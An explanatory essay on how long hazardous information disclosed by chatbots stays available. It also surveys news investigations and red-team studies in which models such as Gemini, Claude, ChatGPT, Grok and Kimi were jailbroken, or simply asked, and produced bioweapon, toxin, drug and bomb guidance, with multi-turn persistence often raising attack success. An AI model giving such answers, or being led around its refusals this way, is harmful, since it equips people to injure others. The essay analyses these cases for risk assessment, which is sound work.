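# Permanence of Hazardous Information Once an AI Model Has Disclosed It

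## Hazardous information and the senses in which a disclosure can be permanent

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers train the models to refuse requests for that material, but the models sometimes answer anyway. A user might save a dangerous answer and post it on a public website. The developer may hear about it days later and train the model to refuse the same request, but that does not remove the post.

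A disclosure occurs when a model outputs hazardous information to a person, and a transcript is the saved record of the conversation. It is hard to say whether posting a transcript online makes the disclosure permanent. The text will very likely survive somewhere, but a stranger might not be able to find it a year later, and people who read it might not be able to use it.

### What counts as an information hazard

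The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). It is a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it.

The word "true" leaves out a good deal of what chatbots produce. Models sometimes output falsehoods in a confident tone, which researchers call hallucination, and a transcript of useless instructions can stay online for decades without being an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. (It might still injure someone who tries to follow it. Bostrom sets the harms of false information aside, since many of them are obvious.)

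An information hazard is a risk, so information can be hazardous even if it has never caused harm and never will. An explanatory post written for Convergence Analysis suggests saying "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific reason to expect harm, because otherwise the term would cover all of biology. Even when information is hazardous, Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger.

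Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which information is transferred, and four of these forms are relevant to AI disclosures. Parents who have hidden a child's birthday presents and want to keep the surprise can illustrate all four. The example is minor, but Bostrom counts spoiled surprises among the harms that true information can cause.

A note telling a child which cupboard and shelf hold the hidden presents is a data hazard because it gives specific details that are ready to use. The remark that parents tend to buy presents weeks early and keep them in the house is an idea hazard. It contains no details, but a child who hears it can work out the rest by looking. An attention hazard requires no new information. The child has always known about the cupboard under the stairs, but a parent draws attention to it by announcing that nobody is to open it this week. A template hazard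 arises when the child watches an older sister who finds her own presents every year and learns her method, including how she puts the wrapping back. Bostrom gives the example of a bad role model, and also mentions processes and ways of organising a firm that competitors might imitate.

A single chatbot answer can contain several of Bostrom's types of information hazard. Detailed steps are data, a passing statement that an approach is feasible is an idea, and a ranking of options draws attention to the top one, even if every option is already in a library. A transcript can also serve as a template because it shows which questions someone asked and in what order, though this extends Bostrom's category to a case he does not discuss.

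The attention hazard is the one people most often overlook, because it applies even to information that is already public. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to search for the most effective ones, so anyone who singles out a few shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

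In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) describes a more serious case from his own field, in which a team assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its methods. Nobody disputed that the work was physically harmless, and specialists already knew it was possible. Most other people would not have made the connection without the news coverage.

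### Jailbreaks, refusals and filters

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) mentions one crowd-sourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. An ordinary question can also lead to a disclosure, because the training missed the topic or because the question looked innocent. Either kind of disclosure is an extraction if someone set out to obtain the hazardous output.

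In refusal training, a developer takes a model that already has hazardous knowledge and trains it further on examples in which the right response to a dangerous request is to decline it. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues note that developers need specific examples of failure to train against. They describe the result as a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers keep finding new openings as developers patch the model.

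Developers usually fix a particular jailbreak only after it has produced harmful output. Often the developer's own testers find the jailbreak, and the output can then stay inside the company. If an outsider finds it, that person already has the harmful text by the time the developer has an example to use in a fix.

A classifier here is a separate program that checks users' messages to the model or the model's replies, and blocks any it flags as dangerous. It works alongside refusal training and can stop an answer the model would have given. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective at reducing accidents and misuse, but warn that some attacks get past them.

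### Compared with what?

Suppose a chatbot explains how to replace the washer in a dripping tap. The user learns something new, but a library book or a neighbour would have served nearly as well, so the chatbot has added little. Counterfactual availability is how easily a person could have obtained the same information without the model. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with what they could do without the model. When counterfactual availability is high, uplift from the information alone tends to be low.

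Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model and others only a baseline such as internet access, then comparing how well each group does at a task. The same comparison appears in OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, which lists five criteria for the risks the company prepares for in advance, including that the risk be "net new". Biosecurity researchers had proposed much the same test before chatbots became a concern. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reserved the high-risk label for information that adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available.

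Some publicly available information turns up in the first search result, but some is scattered across specialist papers that a layperson could not follow. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) applies Bostrom's concept to language models and gives the example of GPT-4, which could supply accurate information in risky domains that was publicly accessible but difficult to find. *No More, No Less* (2026), a paper on restricting what models can reveal, argues that the main danger is a model's ability to take almost anyone through such information step by step, even though the information clearly exists elsewhere.

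That seems right but incomplete. The same paper claims that access to such information was highly safeguarded before language models. This is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's complaint in 2018 that anyone with an internet connection could access dangerous biological data. A more defensible claim is that anyone could access much of the information, but few people could use it.

A saved answer preserves the model's work as well as the facts. If the model gathered scattered material and put it in plain language, later readers of the transcript don't have to do that themselves. The transcript does not preserve live assistance, meaning help from a model that answers follow-up questions and adapts to the user's situation, so a reader who gets stuck on a step can't get further explanation from it.

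### Four things that "permanent" can mean

In the weakest sense, a disclosure is permanent if a copy still exists somewhere, even a single file on one disk. People who say that something is "out there forever" usually mean this. They are usually right, or at least nearly impossible to prove wrong, since nobody can inspect every disk.

A copy can exist without a searcher being able to find it. That depends on where the copy sits, whether search engines list it, who links to it and whether the searcher knows what to look for. Esvelt deliberately left the references out of a paragraph about public hazards, and said so. He argued that each citation of hazardous material looks nearly harmless, but that together the citations bring the details within everyone's reach. A text can therefore become easier to find years after someone posts it, without anybody making a new copy.

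A disclosure can also last in a person who remembers the answer or has learned from it, and deleting files does not change that. But people forget, and someone who skimmed a long technical answer once may retain little beyond the fact that an answer exists. Even that knowledge can still matter, because it is an idea in Bostrom's sense.

The most demanding sense of permanence is that someone can act on the information, which depends as much on the reader as on the text. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist does, because the terrorist may lack money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge (skill that comes from practice and that written instructions only partly convey). They add that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful in practice only to something like a state, whereas a single person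 could exploit a flaw in banking software.

The ability to act on information can also grow or shrink over time. Once the bank repairs its software, an accurate description of the flaw is useless against that bank. But a technique that is too expensive for nearly everyone today may become cheap, making an old text that describes it usable. Lewis and colleagues therefore advise judging a hazard by likely future trends as well as present conditions.

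A harmless example shows how much these meanings can differ. A woman asks a chatbot how to tune a piano and saves the long, accurate reply on her laptop as "notes3". She reads it once and puts the laptop in a drawer. Ten years later the copy still exists, so in that sense the disclosure has been permanent. But she has forgotten what it said, and no one else could find it because no one else knows it is there. Even if she found the file, she could not tune a piano because she has neither the tools nor a trained ear.

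Now suppose instead that she had practised for a year and then thrown the laptop away. The copy is gone and the ability remains.

Each of these senses differs from permanence of harm. OpenAI's criteria also require that a risk be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the damage arrives too fast to stop or cannot be undone. A text could in principle lead to such damage even if it vanished within a week, while one may last for a century without leading to any.

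### Why the model can change and its past output cannot

When people use a chatbot over the internet, the model runs on computers that its developer or a hosting company controls. The host can replace the model's weights or add a classifier, which changes the system for every user from then on. Bengio and colleagues make this point about closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

Later training can change the model's future answers, but it cannot change an answer the model has already given, which is ordinary text on the user's own device. The developer can delete its own record of the conversation and ask a website to take down a post containing the answer. However, it cannot delete a screenshot on a stranger's phone, and it generally cannot find out that the screenshot exists.

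Some models also cannot be recalled. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. They say that removing a model from hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can still obtain it if someone has stored or reposted a copy. The comparison is rough, but a transcript is probably even harder to recall, since a page of text is much smaller than a model and easier to copy.

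An output leads to harm through a series of steps, and the process can stop at any of them. The output has to contain something both true and useful. The user has to keep it, and either act on it or put a copy where other people can reach it. Those people have to find it, perhaps despite friction, which is the extra time, effort, cost or risk of detection involved in getting information that remains available. They then have to understand it, supply whatever it leaves out, and have the materials and the will to go through with it.

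The disclosed text may re-enter AI systems through their training data or web search and be repeated to other users. The jailbreak may also spread separately from the answer, and other people can use it to produce new disclosures until the developer blocks it. Later refusals mainly affect new disclosures and live assistance, and do not change text that has already been saved.

How much a surviving text matters depends on what else is known. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A transcript that supplies one easy piece may therefore be nearly useless when someone posts it, but become much more useful once someone else publishes the hard piece.

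## What AI models have disclosed, and how much of it was new or correct

Most public knowledge of dangerous AI disclosures comes from journalists and security researchers, who describe the transcripts but rarely print them. Their work shows that models have produced alarming text, but it is much less clear whether the instructions in it would have worked, or whether the people who obtained it could have found the same information in a library.

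### What the newspapers found

In April 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of chatbots and biological weapons. Dance, in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, described conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper, more than a dozen in all. (The same text ran in Malaysia as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.)

One of the scientists was David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot explained how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment, then offered a plan for an attack that covered points he had not thought to ask about. A confidentiality agreement stops Relman from naming the product. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he found them insufficient.

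Several of the other conversations came from Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who wrote about information hazards in 2018. Google's Gemini ranked pathogens for him by the damage they could do to livestock industries. Anthropic's Claude gave him a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents, and he thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to model the spread of biological material through the air, on the grounds that the result would be too easy to misuse, but then modelled the spread of pollen over a large city.

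The longest answer went to a scientist in the American Midwest who asked to remain anonymous. He requested a protocol for making a virus that once caused a pandemic, and Google's Deep Research tool wrote 8,000 words. He said that parts of it were wrong but that it could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins found some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make it. The usual concern about chatbots is that they could help amateurs.

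The scientists chose which conversations to hand over, so nobody can use them to estimate how often chatbots behave this way. The Times reported no laboratory tests of the answers, and an expert who calls a plan realistic is judging it only from the text. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because the newspaper withheld the details. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed to its readers.

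The scientists who shared their conversations with the Times were testing the models, whereas the Wall Street Journal investigated ordinary users. *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (CybersecAsia, 2026) dates the Journal's investigation to 25 July 2026. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), its main claim is that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons.

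Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them deadly accurate. Employees thought the instructions were simple enough for a keen high-school biology student to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police, and Herald Business notes that no American law required it to. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that one user obtained detailed instructions for the poison ricin and afterwards wrote about intending to kill their parents. OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

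The experts judged "some" of the exchanges accurate, but the public does not know how many they read, how many they judged accurate, or what they thought of the rest. CybersecAsia's description of the answers as "workable" goes beyond this evidence. Pearl points out that the Journal strongly implied the queries came from real use and not from safety exercises, but never fully explained how OpenAI detected them.

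The users' motives are also uncertain. People familiar with similar conversations on Claude, Gemini and Grok could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or wanted to see what the chatbot would do. Several hundred users is very few for a service that handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, but that count includes only those whose queries were discovered.

### Counting how often models comply

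For NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), reporters repeatedly tested a single jailbreak on OpenAI models. The jailbreak worked 93% of the time on o4-mini, an older model that ChatGPT users could still select, and 49% of the time on GPT-5-mini, the fallback for users who had reached their message limit. Two open-weight OpenAI models gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts.

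GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model, refused all 20 harmful requests that the reporters sent it. This is encouraging, but a model that complied 10% of the time would still refuse 20 requests in a row about 12% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a modest failure rate. It also covered only one jailbreak. The latest versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok refused NBC's weapons questions under the same jailbreak, but other testers have since bypassed the safeguards on several of these companies' models by other methods.

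Many of those other results come from the technology company Cisco. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks over several turns of conversation. Cisco reports success rates across the models of 2.19% to 64.91% for the single prompts and 7.89% to 88.30% for the longer attacks.

Persistence helped against most, but not all, of the models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the attack success rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models. It fell for Amazon's Nova models. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on roughly halved the rate, so two people using what they think of as the same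 model can face quite different safeguards.

In July 2026 Cisco's researchers also told the Wall Street Journal that they had got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* repeats the claim without giving the number of attempts or the success rate. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports it under a headline that mentions 88%. That figure appears to be Grok's result from the May test rather than a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

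The security firm Mindgard reported a jailbreak of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on BBC reporting, the models gave advice on biological weapons and assassinations, then produced ideas on other harmful topics without being asked. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. It says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

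Moonshot replied that its models had shown a high refusal rate in internal tests. This is compatible with Mindgard's finding, since a model can refuse nearly every plain request and still comply with one well-made jailbreak. The coverage gives neither company's figures. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* makes clear that Mindgard did not establish that the advice would work.

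Testers usually record a success whenever the model complies, regardless of the request or the quality of the answer, so these percentages don't measure the probability of harm. NBC's examples of requests that would normally trigger a refusal included both making a poison and defrauding a bank. A weak model that complies every time may be safer than a strong model that complies once in a hundred attempts, because the strong model's answer is more likely to be correct.

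Averages are also the wrong measure when people can save a model's answers, because someone who can keep trying needs only one good answer and can post it and delete the failures.

### Correct and complete

It is useful to ask whether disclosed text is correct, complete, and already public. Early research on jailbreaks paid little attention to the first two questions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) argued that many testers counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse, even when the answer was useless. The paper's scoring method also rated how specific and convincing an answer was, and several well-known jailbreaks scored poorly. Some of them seemed to make the model less capable.

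Nikolić and colleagues measured that loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Grading weapons instructions is difficult and unsafe, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke the models. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss varied widely between jailbreaks, so a garbled answer from one is weak evidence of how accurate another's will be. A person who gets an answer by asking an ordinary question avoids the loss.

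More recent work has better statistics but has not fully solved the grading problem. *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes a method, developed by researchers at the University of Illinois, for calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability that a conversation with a model ends in a catastrophic answer. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, Amazon's Nova Premier and some open-weight models. The bounds account for the limited number of conversations in the sample, but not for mistakes by the ChatGPT-based judge that labels each answer as catastrophic or not. Such a judge could easily label a confident, well-organised but wrong protocol as catastrophic, and a human who is not a specialist might do the same.

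NBC asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten answers about biological weapons from one of the open-weight models that had complied almost every time. Individual steps often looked correct to her, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work as a complete set.

For example, suppose a chatbot writes a bread recipe using the amount of flour from a recipe for two loaves, the yeast from a recipe for one, and the oven temperature from a recipe for flatbread. Each line is accurate in that it appears in a real cookbook, yet the loaf fails. An experienced baker would see the problem at once, but a beginner would miss it and might not be able to work out afterwards which line caused it.

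Longer protocols are more likely to contain an error. If a protocol has 50 steps and each is right 98% of the time, all 50 are right only about 36% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result, which is too strict for some procedures. A reviewer who checks sentences one at a time could call such a text highly accurate even though someone who tried to follow it would probably fail. A reader with enough training could fix the errors and would still be spared much of the drafting, which may be why the Midwestern scientist described his 8,000 words as partly wrong but still thought them a significant help.

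A missing step can matter as much as a wrong one, and it is harder to notice. Expert reviewers may fill a gap from experience without realizing it, so they would tend to overrate how complete the text is for non-experts.

The bad answers are not very reassuring, though, because the model whose answers Batalis reviewed dates from 2025 and was not the best of its time. In one study that the Times cites, ChatGPT outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory protocols. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* describes dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave instructions that the researchers considered accurate. It also argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Even if an old transcript's errors are never corrected, a newer model can produce a new transcript with fewer errors.

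### Was it already public?

AI companies often respond to reports of this kind by saying that the information was already available. Google told the Times that its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and found the contents publicly available and harmless. The companies also argued that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Whether information is public is a separate question from whether it is detailed enough to cause harm.

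The claim that information was public can mean three things. The first is that every fact in the answer appears somewhere in print, which is likely for most answers because models learn largely from published text. The second is that a single document already contained the same facts in the same order with the same explanations. The third is that this particular user would have found and understood the material without the model (counterfactual availability). A company can show the first by supplying references, but it needs much more evidence to show the third.

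A company could test the third claim with the kind of comparison researchers use to measure uplift. Google's review by its own biologists is weaker evidence, because biologists know what to search for and recognise the right paper. Google has not published the review in a form outsiders can check against the transcripts, and the Times has not published the transcripts.

Batalis gives the reply some support. Scientific papers describe their methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work, and she told NBC that a Google search would turn up the information a chatbot has. In the same article, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, argued that access to rare expertise used to be a major obstacle and that the best models now offer it to far more people. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or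 only make existing information easier to find. But making information easier to find can itself be a risk, so the two possibilities can overlap.

A model can add to public material by selecting from it, which shortens a reader's search in the way Bostrom described. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an early exercise in which chatbots listed four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Such a list helps only if the pathogens are well chosen, since a poor choice misdirects readers, and it adds very little if every newspaper already names the same four.

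A model can also add information by combining sources. Two papers may each contain half of a method, and a reader who has never seen them together may not know that they fit. The combination adds nothing when a good manual already contains the whole method, and it misleads the reader when the model joins pieces that don't belong together, as Batalis suspected.

AI models can also explain specialist papers to readers who could not follow them alone. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* said that Grok's answers took away the mystery of laboratory work and warned users about mistakes that are easy to make. The expert thought this widened the pool of people who might try to make chemical weapons. Formal papers often omit such practical warnings because their intended readers learned them in training.

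This adds little for a reader who already has the expertise, or when a clear beginner's book exists. Pearl discusses a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a lot, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. He says a decent book on off-road riding would probably have served as well. The company's defence looks right in that case, even though an attack took place.

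A company accused of letting its model reveal a secret can reasonably reply that the information was public. That reply is weak if the accusation is that the model did a week of skilled reading for someone who could not have done it, unless the company can show that the person would have managed anyway. A company can also make this reply and still stop its models from giving the answer. Google said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious of the Times's queries, including the request for the virus protocol, and Anthropic says that it accepts some unnecessary refusals in biology as a precaution.

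### Threats that are not yet widely known

Claude's rodent toxin was supposed to be new, so the claim that everything was already public is hard to apply to it. When the Times asked Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic about the toxin, she said that plausible-sounding text is very different from what a person would need to act, and she did not claim that the information was already public.

Her answer points to a trade-off for anyone who wants to misuse a model. Disclosing a new method is more serious if the method is right, because a published one may be easy to get elsewhere, but a new method is also less likely to be right. Other people have already tried the published method, while only experiments can show the reader whether a method the model has just invented is a discovery or a hallucination.

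It is difficult to test whether models can reveal unknown threats, because a researcher needs a threat that is real but not yet public. Esvelt had one for a short time. In late 2024 a group of scientists was about to publish a warning about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. He ran a small experiment before the warning came out and reported it in *Foundation Models May Exhibit Staged Progression in Novel CBRN Threat Disclosure* (2025). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

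Biologists with graduate training had to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two had only web search. The Claude users averaged 28 on the grading scale and the web searchers averaged 43, a difference that was not statistically significant. A baseline drawn from the web scored 36. When someone who had helped write the forthcoming warning then guided the models with questions, Sonnet scored 80 and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5.

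Esvelt concluded that models pass through stages. Haiku could not reason about the threat even with expert help. Sonnet could, but only for someone who already understood the danger and so had little need for a disclosure. He suggested that later models might make experts, and eventually people with no training, aware of a new threat.

The study is too small to support strong conclusions. Its comparison group had only two people, and it covered a single case, mirror bacteria, which may be unusually hard or easy to reason about. The participants also knew which organism to think about, so the experiment tested whether they could work out the consequences of an idea, not whether they would have come up with it. Both models are now about two years old. Researchers can't simply repeat the test on newer models, because the warning is public and those models may have been trained on it. They would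 need another real threat that a few people know about and have kept quiet.

### An alleged real use

In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group. They said he had been trying to extract ricin. A lead investigator told the Times that the man had looked for advice on his preparations from ChatGPT and from Google searches with AI features.

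This is an allegation by investigators, not a court's finding. The Times account omits the physician's questions and the systems' answers, so it is impossible to say whether he received correct instructions, general chemistry or a refusal. It is also unclear what he would have done without the systems, since he had medical training and ricin is a well-known poison that has long been used in crimes.

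OpenAI's spokesperson said that, according to public reports, the user had looked for information that was already accessible online. That may well be true, but the spokesperson cited press coverage, not the conversations that could settle the point. Google said it did not have enough information to comment.

A report that Anthropic published in September 2026 also involves trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes its five cases, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Whether a paper is public matters more for users like these than for amateurs, because they can understand it. They are also best able to notice and correct a chatbot's mistakes.

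## How private AI conversations become public copies

A chatbot's answer usually starts out on the user's screen and the company's servers. It becomes public when someone makes a copy that other people can reach. A user might do this on purpose by posting a screenshot, or by accident by using a share button to send a conversation to one colleague, without knowing that search engines will list it.

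The person who makes a copy is often not the person who can delete it.

| Route | Who makes the copy | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or pasted text | The user, then anyone who saves or reposts it | Each holder; a website can also remove posts from its own pages |
| Share link | The AI company, when the user presses "share" | The user or the company |
| Search listing | The search engine | The search engine, which normally follows the AI company's settings |
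| Web archive | The archive's software | The archive, sometimes at the request of the site's owner |
| Research dataset | Researchers who collect and release chats | The researchers, but only for the official version |
| Published report | The tester or newsroom | The publisher, but only for its own page |

Screenshots are the hardest to trace, because a picture of a conversation has no link to the original. Testers and reporters tend to be more careful than ordinary users. The New York Times described its biology transcripts but withheld the details, and other newsrooms have acted similarly. Share links have produced by far the largest known exposures, mostly by accident.

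### Grok's share button

When a user of xAI's chatbot Grok pressed "share", Grok created a web page containing the conversation and gave the user its address to send to other people. *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, Forbes, 20 August 2025) reported that xAI also made these pages available to Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo without warning users. TechRadar's *Your Grok chats are now appearing in Google search* adds that the pages lacked a "noindex" tag, which sites use to ask search engines not to list a page.

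Google estimated that it had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Many were mundane, such as requests to write tweets, but others contained medical questions, uploaded files, and at least one password. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had used Grok to summarise his blog posts for his team, was surprised to learn from Forbes that Google had listed the summaries.

Martin also found conversations in which Grok gave instructions for making fentanyl and methamphetamine, building a bomb and writing malware. Others described methods of suicide, and one set out a detailed plan for assassinating Musk. xAI's rules prohibited using Grok to harm human life or develop weapons of mass destruction, but its website was publishing the answers. Nolan (2025) reviewed some of the transcripts for Fortune in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* and also saw drug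 instructions and the assassination plan.

Neither journalist said how many of the conversations were dangerous or gave an expert's view of whether the instructions would work. The figure of 370,000 covers every kind of conversation, so it does not measure how much hazardous information leaked. Martin thought security engineers and professional testers had probably started some of the conversations about drugs and bombs. If so, those conversations are weak evidence of how many people wanted to build a bomb, but strangers could still read them as easily as any others.

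It is unclear how much xAI removed afterwards. The company did not respond to Forbes's detailed questions. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported that a search on the Thursday after the Forbes report found nearly 300,000 conversations. That is about 70,000 fewer than Google's earlier estimate, but such estimates are rough, so the difference does not prove that xAI had taken pages down.

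Before the Forbes report came out, the investigative outlet Digital Digging said in *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) that Grok chats were quickly disappearing from Google. If that was right, the removal was partial or temporary, since Forbes still found hundreds of thousands of them.

People on X had been warning since January that search engines were listing Grok conversations, so by then anyone interested had had about seven months to save them. A few people had begun to publish conversations deliberately. Martin describes marketers who discussed sharing Grok chats that mentioned their businesses, in the hope of rising in Google's results, though it is not clear that this worked.

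### ChatGPT's links, and the copies in the archive

OpenAI had faced similar complaints a few weeks earlier. According to Heise's *Private chats with Grok can be found publicly via Google*, though, a shared ChatGPT conversation stayed out of search engines unless the user also ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Many people apparently misunderstood the box, even though a disclaimer mentioned search results.

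OpenAI removed the feature after Fast Company reported that thousands of conversations were appearing in Google search results (Morris, 2025). The company called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that made it too easy to share things by accident.

Published counts of the exposed ChatGPT conversations differ widely. An early count was just over 4,500. Digital Digging reported that OpenAI had cleared nearly 50,000 from Google's index. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a researcher who had scraped (automatically downloaded) almost twice that number, and OpenAI did not dispute the figure. Different people made these counts at different times, and none is a complete total.

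The conversations remained on the web after they were cleared from Google. Digital Digging, working with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur, found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. The conversations were complete and stayed readable in the archive even where the original link had stopped working.

The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) described the conversations as still accessible through internet searches, which is slightly misleading. Google had stopped listing them, which made them much harder to find. A person could no longer come across one by searching for its subject, but someone who knew to look in the archive could still read it.

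The archive also held conversations with other chatbots. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reported that more than 130,000 conversations were readable there.

Digital Digging described most of the archived ChatGPT conversations as harmless. Its worrying examples, none of which involved weapons, were a lawyer planning to buy land cheaply from an indigenous Amazonian community, a political critique that could endanger its writer in Egypt, and a researcher documenting their own academic fraud. The episode is good evidence that shared conversations can outlast an attempt to remove them, but it provides almost no evidence of how many contain information that others could misuse to cause harm.

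Shared Claude conversations also turned up in search results in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of them. The phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the link. Anthropic said that users control whether to share a conversation, and that third parties may archive whatever they make public.

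### What the research datasets contain

Researchers also collect conversations and release them in bulk to study how people use chatbots. These public copies are in one respect more durable than a web page, because other researchers download and keep the whole dataset.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) probably covers the widest range of chatbots. It contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. The researchers used the Wayback Machine to find the addresses of shared conversations, then had an automated browser open each page and record the text. The Grok conversations run from December 2024 to October 2025, so shared Grok chats were still reaching the archive two months after the Forbes report.

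Two older collections came from services whose users had agreed, knowingly or not, to let researchers keep their conversations. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for consent to share their logs, and Yan and colleagues put its current size at about 3.2 million conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-CHAT-1M*, a set of one million conversations with 25 models, collected between April and August 2023 on a free website whose terms of use allowed publication.

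All three research teams used automatic filters to estimate how much of the material was harmful:

| Dataset | What the researchers counted | Share that OpenAI's filter flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHARECHAT | Individual messages | 2.9% of users' messages, 3.2% of replies |
| WildChat (original release) | Individual messages | 6.05% of users' messages, 5.18% of replies |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Whole conversations | About 5% |

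The LMSYS figure is not directly comparable with the others, because a single flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. SHARECHAT's lower rates may also reflect which conversations people choose to share, which Yan and colleagues point out are probably those they consider appropriate or valuable. Someone who had obtained instructions for a poison would have a good reason to keep the conversation private, though the Grok case shows that some people share such things anyway.

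A more serious problem is that these filters don't check for hazardous information. Yan and colleagues also used Detoxify, which rates text for rudeness, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on people's identity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's filter sorted messages into five categories (sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm), none of which covered information that could help someone make a weapon.

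For example, a toxicity filter would probably flag a furious restaurant review but pass a polite, accurate explanation of how to copy the key to the restaurant's front door, although only the explanation would help a burglar. Technical protocols usually have the same calm tone. The filter can also flag a murder scene in a detective story even when the scene contains no hazardous information.

The filter flagged 54,427 conversations in Zheng and colleagues' collection, more than 60% of them in the sexual category. The researchers also counted apparent jailbreaks, treating one as successful if the filter had flagged any of the model's replies in the conversation. They found 109 successes for GPT-4, 77 of which involved sexual content. Most of the "successful jailbreaks" counted in such a dataset therefore involve something other than weapons information.

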